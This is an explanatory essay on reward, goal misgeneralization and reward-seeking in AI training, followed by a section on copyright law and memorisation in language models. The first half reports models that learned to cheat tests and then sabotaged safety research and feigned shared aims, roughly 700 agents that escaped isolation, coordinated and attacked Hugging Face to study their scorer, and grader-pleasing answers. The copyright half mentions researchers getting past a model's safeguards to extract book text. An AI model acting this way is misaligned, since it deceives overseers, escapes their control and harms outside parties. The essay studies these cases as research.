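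Better evidence comes from schools, where critics complain of "teaching to the test". In 1991 Daniel Koretz and colleagues described a large American school district that had switched to a different standardised test. The average mathematics score of its third-grade pupils fell by about half a school year, then climbed back over the next few years. Pupils who then took the old test for the researchers scored about half a school year lower than earlier pupils had. Much of the recovery apparently came from teachers learning what the new test covered rather than from pupils learning more mathematics.

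Kerr noted that universities want students to gain knowledge but that employers and graduate schools reward grades. He called it rational for students to keep files of old examinations or buy essays. These students know what the university wants, whereas the boat program had no information about the purpose of a race except the points. Language models are in between, because their training text includes many descriptions of what people want.

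Boettger and Greer replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994) that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and may then need to reward one while hoping for the other. This can work with people because, as Kerr acknowledged, some employees care about doing their job well whatever the formal rewards. In a network that starts from random weights, nothing supplies the behaviour that the developer hopes for but does not reward.

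### The right reward and the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze containing keys and chests, rewarding them only for opening chests. Each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how many chests an agent could open, and every key was worth fetching. An agent that valued keys for their own sake, and opened chests along the way, would therefore do almost as well as one that valued only chests.

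The researchers then reversed the proportions. With six keys and three chests, three of the keys were useless, but the agents still tended to collect every key before they opened the last chests. Sometimes they even tried to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what they had already collected. The delay reduced their reward, because with a discount factor of 0.95, a chest opened ten steps late is worth only about 60% as much.

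The agent may have started pursuing keys for their own sake because it came across them sooner and more often than it opened chests. Keys could have gained value by leading to a reward, as the middle room of the corridor did, and kept that value in mazes where they no longer led to one.

In another game, CoinRun, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, agents generally ran past it to the end. Each agent's value function gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent's policy took it through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to go right, while the value function had learned to favour the wall, so the agent had no single goal.

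It is also sometimes unclear whether the learner has made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of the trials they counted. Nothing in training had shown whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem could be a mistake only relative to what the developer intended but had not stated.

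More varied training helps. When 2% of CoinRun's training levels had the coin in a random place, agents became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, and found that the agent could then collect them anywhere. But the training examples have to separate the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) classifies mazes with ten keys and three chests as mostly able to separate the goals, and mazes with three keys and ten chests as mostly unable to. A developer can easily move a coin once someone has thought of it, but it is much harder to construct cases that separate giving true answers from giving answers that graders believe.

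An agent collecting keys resembles a person who keeps collecting certificates after they have stopped being useful. A student who wants grades more than knowledge is a weaker parallel, because grades are still useful to the student.

In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran the best-known experiment on rewards and children's goals. They studied 51 nursery school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some drew after an adult promised them a certificate, some received the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest received nothing. A week or two later, the researchers put the pens out during free play and measured how much of their time the children spent drawing.

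| Group | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Promised a certificate | 9% |
| Given a certificate as a surprise | 18% |
| No certificate | 17% |

The certificate alone did not reduce drawing, since children who got it as a surprise drew as much as those who got nothing. A common explanation is that the promise led children to see drawing as something they did for a reward. The children who were promised a certificate lost some of their existing interest in drawing, whereas the agents acquired a new goal, getting keys, and kept pursuing it after it stopped being useful.

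Psychologists have argued for decades about how general this effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded in a 1994 review that rewards do little harm overall, and Edward Deci and colleagues strongly disagreed after their own review. But Cameron and Pierce also found a negative effect when people expected a material reward just for doing a task, as the children promised a certificate did.

### When one kind of cheating leads to others

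A reward can also teach more than the behaviour it rewards. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment, summarised in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), that trained language models on programming tasks whose automatic tests they could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat, then began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged research on AI safety and pretended to share their developers' aims. Describing the cheating as acceptable in the training instructions largely prevented this other misconduct, although the models still cheated.

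Anthropic compared its models to Edmund in Shakespeare's *King Lear*. People call Edmund "base" because his parents were not married, and he decides to behave as badly as the word suggests. The comparison implies that a model that cheats comes to treat itself as a character who does bad things.

The likeness is loose because Edmund's label comes from other people and he hates them for it, whereas nobody had to insult the model. He also wants his brother's land. And since he is a character in a play, he is not evidence about how people behave. A closer human case would be someone who shoplifts once, begins to think of himself as a thief and then finds other crimes easier.

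The result may occur even if the model has no self-image. In the text a model is trained on, people who cheat often do other bad things too. If the same weights support both, a change that makes cheating more likely could also make the other behavior more likely. OpenAI's reward for a playful style similarly spread mentions of goblins into ordinary conversations. Permission to cheat could break this link, because a model that cheats when its instructions allow it is doing as it was told. In the same way, someone who bluffs at poker doesn't necessarily become more willing to lie to the bank.

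Jose and Stastny tested the finding on Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-weight model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and gave the model hints about how to cheat. They then measured misconduct in invented situations, such as one where the model could frame a colleague to gain influence. Models that had learned to cheat without permission behaved worse than models that had never cheated, but those trained with permission scored about the same. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested, so the remedy may depend on the model or on details of the training.

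Permission has to be present throughout training, so Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same idea in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find flaws in their tests. The model's answers then favoured cheating, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, while the five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance of these four runs scoring highest would be 1 in 126.

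Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misconduct instead of replacing it. When documents linked cheating with a new set of ethical views, models that learned to cheat then expressed those views, as intended. The model's stated belief was therefore a poor predictor of how further training would change the model. Teachers see a milder form of this problem when a pupil can explain a rule but doesn't follow it.

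### Agents that studied their scorer

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack software. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the case with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

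Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for a general way to pass anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They had already worked out the required answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, it did not, so they could have passed without the attack.

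This is a more elaborate version of what Kerr's students did with their files of old examinations. However, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so the pursuit of their own scores doesn't fully explain what they did. METR did not investigate earlier incidents in training, so its report doesn't show which rewards, if any, had encouraged this behaviour. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand long records.

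### Does a learner come to want its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that training a learner with reward does not necessarily make it want reward. He called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. He did not expect ordinary training to produce agents whose main goal was reward.

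His argument starts from the policy-gradient methods he discussed, in which a reward strengthens whatever led the learner to act as it did. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot was recognising and picking up rubbish when the reward came, so training strengthens those processes. If the button played no part in the robot's choice, there was no wish to press it for training to strengthen.

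Turner added that selecting learners by their reward also selects for everything that correlates with the reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, training favours learners that seek red objects as much as it favours learners that seek reward. The CoinRun agents are an example, since they learned to go right. People seem to be another. They come to care about their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system, and most people don't take a drug just because they know it would be intensely rewarding.

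Critics reply that some people do become addicted, and that many others avoid drugs because addiction would deprive them of other pleasures. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Part of this dispute is about whether "target" applies to the algorithm or to the network it trains. An algorithm can be designed to raise the average reward while the network aims for the end of the level.

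Turner later acknowledged that his robot also differs from a language model. The robot starts with no concept of reward, but a language model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore reason about what a grader wants, and if that reasoning leads to a high score, training can strengthen it. Turner still doubted that ordinary training would make reward itself a model's main goal.

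Cheating alone can't show what a model has learned. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that seek reward, or selection by their developers, from models that cheat by rote, such as by writing the expected answers into a program. The two kinds may behave alike in training but differently when the grader's preferences change.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested models by changing their beliefs about those preferences. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, graders preferred one style of programming and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. Suppose the first copy uses the first style 80% of the time and the second copy uses it 30% of the time:

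grader gap = 80% − 30% = 50 percentage points

A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of about 0, and one that favors the users' preference has a negative gap. As a check, the researchers measured a model that others had trained to cheat. Its gap on one style averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

Højmark and colleagues then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more, and their honesty depended more on whether they believed the grader rewarded it. In a separate example, a late version of a model answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and a stray note indicated that a grader would reward even numbers.

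This is evidence against the broad claim that reward doesn't become a goal. The model that answered 4 fit Turner's definition at least once, by choosing the reward over the task. The measurements show a growing tendency, but they don't show that the model cares mainly about reward, and they can't show whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The measurements are also consistent with Turner's account of how training works, since reward may have strengthened thoughts about graders that the model already had.

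### Where the comparison with raising a child fails

Parents also use praise and punishment without knowing exactly what a child will learn from them. But children start with some interest in other people. *Two notions of a goal* argues that people are born with very few goals, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback. That may understate what is inborn, since toddlers readily help strangers.

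In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that 18-month-old children would pick up an object an adult had dropped, without any reward. In a later study, 20-month-olds who had received a toy for helping afterwards helped less than those who had received nothing, much as the promise of a certificate reduced drawing. These results suggest that parents can rely on motives they did not create through rewards. They don't prove that helpfulness is inborn, because the children had already spent many months with people who helped them.

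A network with random weights has no such motives. Pretraining gives it a lot of information about human motives, and it may imitate them. But the experiments on cheating show that later rewards can change which motives it acts on.

Parents also live with the child, so a parent who praises her for tidying her room will probably find the clothes she pushed under the bed. An automatic grader checks only what its developers thought to check. The child can see whether her parents follow their own rules, and can ask why a rule exists. Unlike most released models, she also keeps learning as she acts, so a parent can respond to a new kind of misbehaviour when it first appears. However, developers can examine far more of a model's behaviour than any parent sees of a child's.

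Researchers can also look for warning signs inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled. Parents, by contrast, have to judge a child's motives from what the child says and does.

Finally, developers can copy a model and repeat its training with one thing changed, as in the experiment with opposite beliefs. They can also repeat the training unchanged to see how much the results vary by chance. Jose and Stastny's five ordinary runs used the same model, problems and settings, yet their scores for misconduct ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Parents cannot raise the same child twice, so it is hard for them to know how much their choices affected the way the child turned out.

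## Is training on a book like reading it, and does the law treat it so?

Someone who reads a novel may remember it, learn from its style and write another novel without asking the author's permission. Technology companies argue that training a language model on the novel is similar enough that they don't need permission either. Authors, publishers and musicians have sued several of these companies, so judges have had to decide how much weight to give the comparison with human learning.

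Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy their works. It protects the way they express something, such as the words of a novel, but not the ideas or the style. In the United States, someone who copies a work without permission can argue that the copying was fair use. Courts then weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it has a new purpose and doesn't just replace the original.

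### An argument that both sides have used

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025) records AI companies' case. Meta told the Office that the process behind generative AI "is similar to human learning". The law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey had argued that people, like machines, often copy an author's words when they want only the ideas, and that such copying is frequently fair.

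Some of the companies' opponents have used the same comparison. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), which thirteen authors brought in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, law professors who supported the authors argued that training a model on a book is akin to a person's reading it. If so, the training has the same purpose as the book, which is to be read, and is not transformative. The comparison therefore helps the companies because nobody needs permission to read a book, but it also weakens the argument that training is transformative.

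The main objection to the comparison is that training involves making copies, while reading does not. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), from the same court, Anthropic copied each book it had chosen into a training set, made a cleaned version without page numbers and headers, and converted that into tokens, which it copied repeatedly during training. The plaintiffs contended that the finished model also held a compressed copy. Opponents add that a trained model can produce competing text faster than any human reader could.

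### Two judges in the same court

Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz* on 23 June 2025. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, and had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. The authors argued that training Claude on their books was like using them to teach a person to write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but concluded that they should not. People may have to pay to get hold of a book, he wrote, but charging them each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing would be "unthinkable".

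The authors also feared a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that they could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well, and that copyright law does not protect authors from competition. He ruled that the training was fair use, as was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Later that year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, before any appeals court had considered Alsup's reasoning on training.

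Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey* and called the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt". He argued that training differs from reading in two ways. First, a model learns statistical patterns by predicting missing words and correcting itself billions or trillions of times. This difference is less clear than he suggests, because some neuroscientists think the brain also learns by prediction, although people don't read novels by guessing every word in turn. Second, Meta had created a tool that anyone could use to produce text, whereas a teacher who gives a student a book helps only that student.

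The second difference matters more for the market. Suppose a teacher has 1,000 pupils over a career, and 100 of them write five books each. That makes 500 books over several decades. If 10,000 people each use the same model to write a book a month, they will produce 120,000 books in a year. Chhabria thought that so many new books could reduce sales of human-written ones even if none of them copied an old book. He doubted that they would hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but thought they might prevent the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

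Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta. He considered the training highly transformative, and the authors had offered no evidence that AI-written books were competing with theirs. Meta's expert had found no visible effect on sales shortly after Llama 3's release. A better test would compare the market with what it would be if developers had trained their models without copyrighted books, but the authors had not attempted this. The ruling affects only those thirteen authors, and Chhabria stressed that it does not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

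The two judges disagree mainly about which harms copyright law should prevent. Alsup thought the law protects authors from copying but not from competition, while Chhabria thought it should preserve people's incentive to write. Research on learning can't settle their disagreement, because even if a network learned exactly as a child does, people could still use it to write 120,000 books a year.

Courts had disagreed about training before these two cases. A Delaware ruling, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, rejected fair use for a company that had trained a tool for finding court opinions. Alsup considered his case different because Ross's tool competed directly with Thomson Reuters's own and did not write anything new. The Delaware case went to an appeals court in April 2025.

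### Why the Copyright Office rejected the comparison

The Copyright Office concluded that training a model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, but it rejected the argument that training is transformative because it resembles human learning. It noted that even human learners can't copy whatever they find useful. A student may borrow or buy books to educate herself, but fair use would not let her copy every book in the library.

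The Office also argued that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, shaped by their own personalities and histories, whereas training involves perfect copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed. The contrast between impressions and copies combines the files that developers train on, which are perfect copies, with the weights of the finished model, which usually are not. The Office treats the weights separately, and says they can count as a copy only if they have retained a substantial amount of an author's protected expression.

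The report's legal weight is uncertain. The Office released this "pre-publication" version less than 24 hours before the dismissal of its head, Shira Perlmutter, according to Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* (2025). HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025) noted in July that no final version had appeared.

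### How much text stays in a model?

A model is too small to contain everything it was trained on. Llama 3's training text, for example, was more than 400 times the size of the version with 70 billion weights. The model could still have memorised some passages exactly.

A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann explain that the patterns a model learns can be very general, such as the order of words in a question, or so specific that the pattern is the text itself. For example, researchers gave Llama 3 the first word of Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and then gave each remaining word more than 90%. No general rule of English would make "furiously" so likely after "sleep". A model could therefore contain a copy of a text even if its weights are, as OpenAI described them, large strings of numbers that reflect statistical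 relationships. Google took the opposite position, telling the Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data.

Researchers measure memorisation by extraction, which means giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues the passage word for word. By this measure, GPT-J, a fairly small model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. The data contained more than 200 million documents, so 1% is as much text as about two million average documents. Larger models memorise more, and models are more likely to memorise passages that appear repeatedly in training.

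In 2025 Cooper and other colleagues measured this for whole books. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave a model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This probability is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it will produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). To produce them half the time, it must give the correct tokens an average probability of nearly 99%.

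The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 passed this demanding test for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first plaintiff named in the case against Meta. This helps to explain the evidence in *Kadrey*, where neither side's expert could make Llama produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. We can learn little from that evidence about a book as widely copied and quoted as Harry Potter. The 42% figure also doesn't mean that a user could get that much of the book by asking for it, since the researchers supplied the correct opening of every passage.

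In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by testing commercial models. They gave each model an opening, then repeatedly asked it to continue. They recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96%, but only after they altered the prompts to get past its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

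These results bear on *Bartz* because Alsup assumed that the models had memorised books almost word for word, but relied on the authors making no claim that any infringing text had reached users. He noted that Anthropic had added software to prevent this, and said that authors could bring a different case if such text did reach users. The 2026 study shows that determined users could get past the safeguards on at least one version of Claude, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users receive such text.

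### Are memorised words a copy?

GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Germany over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that the lyrics were present in the models' weights and that this counted as copying. European law allows some copying for the automated analysis of text, but the court held that this exception did not cover lasting memorisation. It also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the requests, responsible for the lyrics ChatGPT produced. The ruling was open to appeal, and the court did not decide whether training is lawful when a model memorises nothing.

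A week earlier, however, the High Court in London had ruled in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the pictures used to train it. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain, so the court did not decide whether training needed permission.

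The two rulings partly reflect different evidence, since the Munich court had seen the lyrics reproduced. American courts have also looked at what a model can reproduce. According to the Copyright Office, Chhabria called it "nonsensical" early in *Kadrey* to claim that the Llama models were themselves infringing works. Another judge allowed a similar claim about Stable Diffusion to proceed because the artists had alleged that protected parts of their works remained in the model. The Office agreed with this distinction. It compared memorised text to a JPEG file, which stores a picture as numbers that software must turn back into an image.

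### What people remember word for word

People generally remember a text's meaning longer than its wording. In 1967 the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played people recorded passages and then repeated one sentence, sometimes with a change. Immediately after hearing the original sentence, people noticed changes to its wording as well as its meaning. After another 80 syllables, or about half a minute, they still usually noticed changes in meaning but were poor at noticing changes to the wording alone.

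With enough repetition, people can remember much more. Many know the words of dozens of songs. John Basinger, an American actor, spent about nine years memorising *Paradise Lost*, which has more than 10,000 lines. Psychologists later tested him by reading him a couple of lines and asking him to continue, much as researchers test a language model. They found his memory of the poem exceptional.

Repetition helps both people and networks memorise text, and much of what people can recite, such as songs and prayers, is also the text that appears most often in a network's training data. They differ in how much they memorise. Basinger needed years to learn one long poem, while a model can retain large parts of popular books as a by-product of learning to predict text. This difference is hard to quantify because Sachs tested whether people recognised a sentence after hearing it once, whereas extraction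 tests whether a model can produce a passage that it may have been trained on hundreds of times.

The law also treats the two kinds of memory differently. A person can memorise a copyrighted novel without infringing, but not write it out and sell it. A model's weights, unlike a person's memory, are a file that can be copied, and Meta lets the public download Llama's. The Copyright Office argues that if the weights contain a protected text, anyone who copies the file may be infringing copyright.

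### Why likeness doesn't decide the law

Comparing training with reading can help answer the factual question of whether a network learns general patterns from books or just stores their text. The evidence shows that it does both. A model that has memorised only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim* may still have learned something about how novels work, much as a reader would. With a famous book, the same model can have learned general patterns and also stored many of the words.

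Whether developers should be allowed to copy books for training is a separate question. The law lets people learn freely from what they read partly because they read slowly, forget most of the wording and can write only a limited number of books of their own. The Copyright Office quotes the law professor Robert Brauneis, who argues that training "transcends the human limitations" on which the structure of copyright depends. If he is right, proving that networks learn just as people do would not be enough to give developers the same freedom as readers.

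Training may still be lawful even if it is unlike human reading. Google scanned millions of library books to build a search engine that shows users where a word appears. The search engine did not learn from the books in anything like the way a person does, but an American appeals court ruled in 2015 that the scanning was fair use because it served a new purpose and did not give readers a substitute for the books.
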